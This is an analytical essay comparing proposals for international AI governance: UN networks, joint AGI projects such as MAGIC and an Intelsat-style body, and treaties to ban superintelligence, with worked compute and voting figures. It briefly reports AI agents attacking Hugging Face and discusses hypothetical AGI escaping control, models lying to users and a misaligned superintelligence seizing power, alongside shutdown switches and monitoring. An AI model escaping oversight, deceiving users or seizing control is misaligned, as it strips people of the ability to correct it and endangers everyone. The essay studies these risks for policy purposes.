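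They recommended six separate schemes instead: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund and a framework for training data. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would link them, and the members hoped it would also link institutions outside the UN. Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue, with no single body in charge, a regime complex. The General Assembly has since created the panel and a yearly version of the dialogue.

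The advisers proposed a standards exchange as one form of coordination. They counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards organisations by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, but found no agreed definitions of terms such as "fairness" and "safety". Two organisations could therefore both call a system safe and mean different things. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and look for gaps, which requires no power over states or companies.

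The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence accepted that, if the risks became more acute, AI might later require institutions with more money and authority to handle verification, enforcement and emergencies.

Two years later, some governments wanted to revisit this. In September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. As quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the text calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for standards and verification. The institution would also convene states when AI reached certain levels of ability.

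The call is not binding, and its supporters have not settled on a design. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA. The Romanian outlet DCNews, in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN but wanted to keep other options open in case some governments rejected anything under the UN. Støre saw a role for the G7 and the G20, a group of large economies, because they are more focused. Neither the United States nor China was among the 22 states that DCNews counted as supporters.

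The World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, has an AGI council led by Bengio and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI safety institute. The council's 2026 papers, listed on its *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* page, include a framework for global governance and coordinated action. In a May paper, the council argues that governments should prepare for AGI without waiting to know when it will arrive, and recommends planning for several scenarios and taking steps that would be worthwhile in any of them. In July, it suggested that new AI abilities might show up in cybersecurity before they appear in standard tests, which would give a specialised assessment body a specific area to monitor. The Forum can bring companies and officials together to discuss such ideas, but it cannot require them to act.

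Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), draw on a wider range of precedents in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that people have governed global risks before, "from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases", and must now do the same for AI. The institutions that handle these two risks work very differently. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, while the World Health Organization depends mainly on governments to report outbreaks.

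Üzümcü's former organisation, the OPCW, may be a better model for AI than either. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants because some industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. AI is also a mostly private technology with many civilian uses. However, the inspectors check compliance with a clear ban on chemical weapons, and states have not agreed on a comparable ban for AGI.

Mary Robinson has supported both a dedicated body and a network. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, she repeated a call for an international AI safety body that The Elders, a group of former leaders she then chaired, had made in 2023. After the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, The Elders also welcomed the idea of the UN connecting existing institutions. The two positions are compatible, since a safety body could be part of a network. By November 2026,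 Robinson also wanted a pause in AI development, according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*.

### Centralised or fragmented governance

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international institutions to compare the two approaches in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that a central body could have more political power, avoid duplicated work and make participation easier. Tanner and colleagues note that a G7 summit with AI executives, the first UN Dialogue and a meeting of the UN's telecommunications agency all took place within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. A small country with few AI specialists would struggle to prepare for all three.

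Fragmentation also allows forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give them the result they want. A developer's home country could choose the body with the weakest safety rules. But forum shopping can help when an institution is stuck. In the 1990s, states that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines left slow UN weapons talks and negotiated their own treaty in about a year. The resulting treaty was stronger, but the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, did not join it.

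Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned that a large, centralised institution can be slow and too brittle to adapt when circumstances change. More members can slow negotiations. The first round of world trade talks, in 1947, took 23 countries about seven months, while the Uruguay Round, with more than 120 participants and a much broader agenda, lasted over seven years. A central body also has to choose between strict rules that keep states away and weak rules that attract them. Several smaller agreements can avoid this choice by setting stricter rules for the states willing to accept them.

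The three authors concluded that a well-designed central body could help govern a coherent set of issues, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate institutions began to coordinate. Six years later, AI governance is still fragmented, with the UN, the G7, the Council of Europe and China's new organisation working on parts of it.

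IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion article by a former OECD official, argues that this scattering leaves no one to take charge if something goes wrong. Yet its examples of quick action are specialised bodies. Governments set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. The Task Force has no founding treaty, but many countries outside it follow its standards, and its public lists of countries with weak controls make banks more cautious about doing business there. Specialised bodies may start sooner than a UN agency, but they can also lose the members they most need. The United States withdrew from the global minimum tax, another of the article's examples, after Donald Trump returned to office.

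Some tasks tolerate fragmentation better than others. Two scientific panels can correct each other's mistakes, and regulators can compare competing standards. But overlap could be dangerous in an emergency. If an AGI escaped its developer's control, governments would have little time to argue about which institution should respond. A network would need to decide in advance who receives the alarm, who investigates and which national authority can order a shutdown. The AI office that the UN's advisers proposed could help governments prepare such a plan, but it could not force them to follow it.

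## An international project to build AGI jointly

The agencies and networks described so far would supervise AGI that companies and rival governments build separately. Other writers want several governments to build it together, in one project they fund and oversee.

Supporters of a joint project assume that somebody will build AGI whatever regulators do. If the leading developers worked in one project, they would have less reason to put speed before safety, and they could stop when something looked wrong. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this the main attraction. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the ability to pause for even a few months at a time as potentially "hugely valuable".

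A joint project could also start safety checks earlier. Under the UN licensing plan, Halden had to build and run its AGI before an auditor could examine it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that such checks come too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. Staff of a joint project could monitor the training and stop it. Safety researchers could study the models directly instead of asking companies for access.

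The project would also give other countries a say in AGI and a share of its benefits. Few could afford to build it alone. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge estimated that by 2030, after investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, a training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) concludes that the alternatives to a joint project are projects run by the largest technology companies or by single states. He accepts that his argument weakens if better algorithms make so much compute unnecessary.

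How much a joint project reduces racing depends on who joins. If the United States and its allies ran one and China stayed out, their companies might stop racing one another, but the race with China might intensify.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

CERN pools the money of more than twenty countries to build particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. A "CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory that does only safety research, like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined. It can also mean a public research centre that gives university scientists access to large computers and trains models for medicine or climate science. In the most ambitious version, the project itself trains the world's most advanced models, possibly as the only organisation allowed to do so.

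A safety laboratory or a research centre could open next year without anyone's permission, but neither would end the race, and a research centre that published its methods might speed it up. A project to train the most advanced models would have little effect on the race unless it was far ahead of everyone else or stopped them from competing.

The comparison with CERN suits the research centre best. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, while an AGI project would have to keep its most important results secret. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and the fusion project ITER as precedents for controlling a technology by concentrating the equipment in one place. But cost, rather than law, stops countries from building their own giant colliders or fusion reactors. Several companies can already afford to train leading AI models, so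 a joint AGI project could be the only one only if governments banned the others.

Governments could instead share the computers and leave the research to others. Developers would train their own models in an internationally supervised computing centre, where supervisors would check what each of them ran. This idea divided the Millennium Project's Delphi panel more than any other. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a similar "compute bank", which researchers would use remotely while its operators monitored their use. Sharing computers would preserve a variety of approaches, which a single laboratory might stifle. But the developers would still compete with one another, and those with their own data centres could avoid supervision unless the law required them to use the shared ones.

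### MAGIC: one developer and a ban on the rest

MAGIC is the most exclusive design. A treaty would create a heavily guarded institution and give it the exclusive right worldwide to train AI above a set amount of compute. Member states would ban larger training runs on their territory and order cloud computing companies to block them. To keep the ban effective as chips became cheaper, members would track advanced chips in a register and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke its rules.

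Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which they wanted to lower as algorithms improved. GPT-4, already on sale when they made this proposal, had taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Belfield's estimate, twenty times the limit. The limit would have stopped companies from training successors to their ordinary products, long before anyone reached AGI.

Inside MAGIC, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them until they could prove the models safe. They would build something more capable only after that. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Nobody can currently produce such a proof, so MAGIC might stay at this first stage for years. Its designers would accept that delay. They also expect safer models to perform worse than ordinary ones given the same computing resources, a penalty they call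 a "safety tax". Without the ban, developers of ordinary models would overtake MAGIC.

Safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. For example, if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model, an outsider could apply the method to the largest existing model and make it far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that MAGIC review its research before sharing it, even with member states.

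All countries could join and share the benefits, but only a few carefully chosen scientists would see the most advanced work. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with every member. Profits from general-purpose systems might follow. The proposal contains no voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide whether a system was safe enough to release. It also does not address whether governments would accept the ban, though it suggests that the United States and a few other countries could start with bans of their own.

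Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, considers a global agency that would be the main controller of an AGI. He has in mind an "open agency" design, which Hausenloy and colleagues describe as separating a system's model of the world from the parts that plan and act. Bullock thinks this arrangement would have significant benefits but sees "immense challenges" in achieving it.

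### How Intelsat divided the votes

A project can also give its leading state more control than the other members. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat). The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system.

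The United States had the technology to build the satellite system alone, but President Kennedy's government preferred to share it. The government wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it expected a private system run by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, to serve only rich countries. COMSAT, a private company created by an American law of 1962, managed Intelsat and hired other firms to build the satellites. Members invested in Intelsat and received satellite service, access to the technology and a share of the returns. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969. A Soviet rival followed in 1971 but stayed small.

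Each member's votes matched its investment share, which the founders based on expected use. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the original shares. The United States had 61.0 votes out of 100, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. The remaining members had 9.9 between them.

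Members tried to agree unanimously. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast decided most questions, so the United States could win alone. Fourteen important matters, including budgets and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had:

61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5 votes.

The United States had a veto over everything on this list, because all the other members together had only 39 votes. But it also needed votes from other members. Britain's 8.4 were not enough, but Britain and France had enough together, with 14.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree.

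After 60 days without a decision, the requirement for some of these matters, such as contracts and launches, fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so with their support the United States could proceed even if every European member objected.

Every founder's share shrank as new countries joined, but the newcomers' original shares could not exceed 17% in total. The lowest American share this could produce was

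61.0 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%,

which kept the veto and the majority however many countries joined.

The other founders accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. Its replacement, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), took effect in 1973 and ended the United States' power to veto decisions alone. No member of the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed the support of either at least four members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three members, regardless of their voting shares. With 40%, the United States could still block the first route, because the others had only 60%, but it needed three other board members to block the second.

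Forethought concludes from Intelsat, which took only two years to set up, that a few allies can agree quickly if they start with a temporary treaty and postpone their hardest disputes. With AGI, however, a promise to renegotiate later may be worth much less. American dominance of satellites was certain to fade as other countries caught up, but a country that controlled AGI first might become more dominant each year, and would then have little reason to give up votes.

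AGI is also likely to have far more important military uses than satellites did, which makes sharing it harder. The US government had a monopoly on American rockets, so it could decide who launched satellites, while private companies own most AI chips and lead the research. One difference favours sharing. The United States needed no other country's technology for its satellites, but it depends on foreign suppliers such as ASML and TSMC for AI.

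### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The 2025 paper recommended Intelsat as a model but did not design a project. Forethought published a design in January 2026, including a draft treaty, but warned that many details are probably wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen partly for their role in making chips. Other countries, including China, could join by investing. Taiwan could join too, but it would not be a founder, despite being home to the chipmaker TSMC, because making it one might keep China away.

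The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or trained models above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. Other countries and private investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. The 10²⁷ FLOP limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

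Washington could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the limits on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. But the draft treaty leaves out the second condition, and the first might not constrain the United States at all. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold only 77% of the shares. Counting only shares that carry votes, the American proportion would be

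52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%,

just over two-thirds. The United States could then make major decisions alone. Four dissenting founders could stop it only if the treaty included the second condition.

The design adds physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models and give each founder part of the key, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them. Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. A government that seized a working data centre might get a usable copy before anyone shut it down.

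### Open investment and an allied partnership

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a much smaller change. It would leave development to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world, including those of rival states, buy shares in them. The company's home government, probably the United States, would regulate it and could stop unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise it or force foreign owners to sell. Bostrom expects investors to defend an arrangement that protects their property. He also believes established company law would hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AGI.

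Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure his plan is slightly more equal, but both are extremely unequal.

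Control could be even more unequal than ownership. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote each and others, which founders might receive, carry 1,000. If 1% of shares carried 1,000 votes, their holders would have about 91% of all votes. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only examples and would prefer to spread votes widely, but his model does not guarantee a wide spread.

Belfield proposes a partnership between companies, the US government and its allies. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, later absorb the remaining projects, and finally negotiate with adversaries. Starting small lets governments find problems before spending hundreds of billions. But it may be too slow, since Belfield expects enormous training runs by 2030 and thinks the institutions he describes could take years or decades to build.

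| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the system | Member states | The project's investors, with a US majority | Shareholders in any country | The United States, its allies and companies |
| Who votes | No rule proposed | Countries, by investment | Shareholders, by number and type of share | Partners, under US leadership |
| Who gets access | Members get approved results | Members, with limited access for countries in good standing | Customers, within the home government's limits | Partners, with advanced chips as the main incentive |
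| What outsiders may do | Train only below the compute limit | Train only below a higher limit, or lose AI trade | Compete, unless governments restrict them | Import advanced chips only if they regulate AI to an agreed standard |

### The danger of a monopoly

A joint project that succeeded could become the most powerful organisation in the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first developer of superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Forethought admits this is speculative. If it is right, a small group that captured the project could rule everyone, and spreading ownership across many countries beforehand would do little to prevent that.

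Supporters reply that the alternative could be a monopoly held by one country or one company. Members of a coalition have a reason to watch one another, because each fears losing power to the rest. This is a good argument for preferring a joint project to a national one, but it is less convincing against several well-regulated companies, whose competition also limits what any one of them can do. Forethought tentatively prefers a joint project to private development, but names the concentration of power among its main doubts about that choice.

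Bostrom points out that competition also has a drawback, because a company that refuses to develop a harmful product may lose the business to a rival. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several.

### Theft, and the companies' lead

Concentrating AGI development in one project would make it an obvious target for spies. MAGIC's computers would have no internet connection, and its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo strict background checks and face prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that secrecy is possible even with about 130,000 workers. It is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb before the first test.

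Today's companies are hardly safer. Belfield wrote in 2024 that none had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, so none could be expected to protect against criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone foreign governments. One site with excellent security might be harder to steal from than several with poor security, but each additional member country brings more people who need access. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would encourage more varied research but be harder to protect and control.

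In every design except perhaps Bostrom's, the leading companies would have to give up part of their advantage. MAGIC would outlaw their most advanced work. Forethought's project would hire one or more of them, as Intelsat hired satellite builders, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise do. That might win over the companies that got the contracts, but the others would still have to stop. Larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this in exchange for more control over the final stages, but that is a bad trade if the control fails.

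### Countries left outside

A state that expects the project to give its rivals lasting superiority has a strong reason to build its own AGI, steal the project's AGI or attack its data centres. MAGIC would respond with export controls and an open offer of membership. Export controls would no longer restrain a country that can make its own advanced chips. Bostrom would let rivals buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, so that they also profited from the AGI. Rivals would still depend on the home government, which might restrict sales of the best systems for military reasons.

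Forethought's proposal would offer non-member countries in good standing a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms are attractive to a small country with no prospect of building AGI. China, however, would be giving up its own programme in return for promises from a project in which the United States held most of the votes, and it would have little means of enforcing those promises once the project had succeeded.

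## A treaty that forbids or delays AGI and superintelligence

The members of a joint project would still be building AGI, even if more carefully. Other proposals would have governments forbid superintelligence, and usually AGI too, until researchers know how to control it.

### The case for stopping

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Engineers shape an AI model's behaviour through a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of weights, rather than writing it line by line. They cannot read the model's aims in those weights or correct a wrong aim by hand.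 Companies also struggle with easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could take control from people permanently. It might kill them all to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI and co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, made a similar case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026). He writes that people decide when to use a nuclear weapon, but a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. He calls this the ultimate "principal-agent problem", the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your aims rather than their own. He says no technical solution is in sight.

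Estimates of the risk are opinions that nobody can check against past cases. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is far more than people accept elsewhere, since nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Opponents of a ban therefore have to do more than point out that the risk is uncertain. They need a reason to think that it is very small or that a ban would not reduce it.

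Supporters want a treaty because stopping alone achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A company that fears the result may still carry on because its rivals will. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to Lord Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

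Supporters of such a treaty also want to stop AI development early. Nobody can predict how much training produces a dangerous ability, so a government that waits for clear evidence may wait too long. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control what people run on their chips as well as what they train, which is much harder.

### Three agreements compared

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a short draft treaty that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Later writers credit the draft to both Miotti and Akash Wasil. The agreement by Scher and colleagues is much longer, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and lists provisions for a "conditional AI safety treaty", under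 which developers could keep training larger models as long as auditors found the risk acceptable.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Safety rules above 10²¹ FLOP, a ban above 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring above 10²², a ban above 10²⁴ | A compute threshold that AI safety institutes would choose |
| What it forbids | Developing, owning or using systems above the limit, and any AGI or superintelligence | Training above the limit, any superintelligence, and research that brings it closer | Continuing to develop a model that auditors find too risky |
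| Exemptions | None stated | Running existing models, and approved uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | None for an international laboratory |
| Supervising body | An agency that members would negotiate later | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body | A network of national AI safety institutes |
| Penalties | None | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack | None specified, though states must enforce a pause |
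| How the ban ends | The agency finds compelling evidence that it can build these systems safely | No end date, but the council can change the agreement | No rule for ending a pause |
| How a country leaves | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and it gives up its large groups of chips | No rule |

Although the first two drafts share a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they treat existing models differently. Miotti's draft forbids members to possess or use any system above the limit, including older ones. GPT-4 was well above the limit, so a country that joined would have had to withdraw it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Their agreement limits further training of these models but lets people keep running them, partly because developers have released many of them openly and nobody can recall the copies.

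Each draft also needs a definition of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition. They therefore presume that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor would need to prove only how much compute the developer used. The rule also covers harmless models, unless the technical body grants an exemption.

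Even if a treaty limited compute, better algorithms could produce more capable models from the same compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could use only approved techniques, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to agree in writing before training began. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to stop progress.

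Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two countries ratified it, so it could start without the United States or China and have almost no effect on AGI. Until its members created an agency, they would report their own chips and refer suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where a veto could block any response.

Scher's council also has a veto problem because it decides by consensus. Either the United States or China could block an unannounced inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules. Each would still have its intelligence agencies, and the draft lets any member act against a serious threat without asking the council first. The agreement between the two countries would therefore depend mainly on what each could detect and threaten by itself. Other members would have no vote, even on amendments.

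The conditional treaty depends on the quality of the audits. Scholefield's team wants AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, to examine each model at intervals during training and be convinced that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. But the United Kingdom's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty text leaves the institutes to decide how strict to be, the same choice that a licensing authority would face under Glenn's plan. If they were strict, the treaty would amount to a ban. Scholefield's team also notes that an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so other countries would have to trust the American institute's judgement of American companies.

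In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. All the limits are guesses, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need.

### How long would sixteen chips take?

Scher's agreement would require owners to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a registered, monitored facility. Owners could keep smaller groups anywhere. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to register anything.

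An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when it calculates with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that some developers use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes 50% utilisation, meaning that they achieve half their top speed. The largest unregistered group would then reach the banned total of 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ / (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

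or about two years. With the more common 16-bit numbers the chips run at half the speed, and it would take about four years. Either would be very slow for a secret project, which is why Scher and colleagues chose 16. The same chips would pass 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about a week.

The limit protects less well against further training of existing models, which becomes illegal at 10²³ FLOP. Someone could download a powerful open model and reach that total in about 73 days on 16 chips, too few to require registration. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double the time to about five months.

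Miotti's draft sets the threshold for safety rules at 10²¹ FLOP, which is so low that 16 chips would pass it in less than a day. A university student's experiment could therefore require the safeguards the draft gives as examples, such as an outside audit.

### The campaign for a ban

In October 2025, researchers, public figures and tens of thousands of others signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists signatories as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Such breadth is unusual, but it was easier to achieve because the demand is so short. The statement does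 not set a compute limit, specify who decides when scientists agree, or propose penalties, so its signatories could disagree about every row of the table above.

Legislators took up the demand in 2026. In February, Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, asked the government to lead an international pause. On 8 September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. It would impose a ban in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international one. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with similar aims, and ControlAI has circulated its own draft in Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control.

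Miotti wrote again in TIME on 23 September, while world leaders were meeting at the United Nations. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments not to wait for another "warning shot". Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls to slow the race and coordinate, but said the urgency required practical solutions. Common Dreams reports in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that Representative Yassamin Ansari has also argued, in a post on X, that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

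The campaign is prominent, but its legal progress is modest. Bills from British MPs outside the government rarely become law without the government's support, and the White House rejects any global scheme to control AI. Miotti counts Vice President JD Vance's advice to AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", as a sign of momentum, but advising companies to stop is much less than supporting a law that makes them. Miotti also wrote much of the campaign's material himself, including the 2023 treaty, the TIME and LBC articles and the Persuasion essay. Francis Fukuyama's name appears above that essay only in an advertisement for a talk he was giving.

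### Lost benefits

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti published in Persuasion a month later, argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use it to develop a vaccine quickly. It might also help with asteroids, climate change or famine. A ban that prevented the harm would also block these benefits.

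Supporters answer that they want to keep most of these benefits. Scher and colleagues would allow existing models to run, encourage research on specific uses such as drug discovery, and let the technical body exempt larger medical models from the limit. This is a good reply for tasks that specialised AI can do, but a ban would still delay discoveries that only a much more general system could make.

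Whether the delay is worth it depends heavily on how much a ban would reduce the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves

0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million

lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a ban would cost 6 million lives a year, and it would take about 67 years for the losses to equal the gain. But if the ban cut the risk by only half a percentage point, that would take less than seven years. The calculation ignores future generations, whom extinction would prevent from ever living, and counting them would favour the ban. So a person can agree that AI is more likely to help than to harm and still support a ban, provided the remaining risk is large enough.

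### Chips that could restart the race

Under Scher's agreement, data centres would keep their chips and use them to run existing models, so a government that decided to break the agreement would already have the hardware. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, at the speed and utilisation assumed above, would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. A training run a thousand times larger would take about four months. Other countries might have little time to notice and respond.

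Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided against it because people would lose the use of today's AI. They rely instead on constant monitoring, possible limits on chip production, and concentrating chips in known places, where governments can disable them more easily. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Governments might hesitate to install these switches, because an enemy who took control of them could disable much of a country's AI at once.

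### Bans that might never end

Scher's agreement has no expiry date. Its drafters suggest lifting the ban once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and agree on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the next systems. These conditions appear only in the commentary, and the articles leave the decision to the council. If either the United States or China refused to lift the ban, it would continue for everyone.

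The conditions could also be hard to meet. Researchers would have to show that a method works on superintelligence by testing it on much weaker systems, which may behave differently. Miotti's draft addresses this by having the future agency research very powerful AI. The agency could gather better evidence, but would have to take some of the risk the treaty exists to prevent.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments can end a long ban early if the problem proves easy, whereas a five-year pause might run out before anyone solved it. They also expect governments to need years to deal with unemployment and concentrated power, even if alignment proves simple. Members could argue for lifting the ban at reviews held every three years, but the council wouldn't have to agree.

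A long ban would also require prolonged surveillance. Governments would track chips, interview AI researchers and monitor where they work, and an authoritarian government could use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give lasting power to between one and ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but if it is far away or impossible, people would live under surveillance for little benefit.

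### Force against countries outside the agreement

The most controversial article in Scher's agreement authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. Members could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. They should normally try sanctions and appeal to the Security Council first, keep the response proportionate and explain publicly what would make them stop. They could not annex territory or use the threat as an excuse to overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

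That promise would not bind the country under attack, because a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments claim a right to strike before an imminent attack, but treating a training run as an imminent attack would extend that claim considerably. The council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike.

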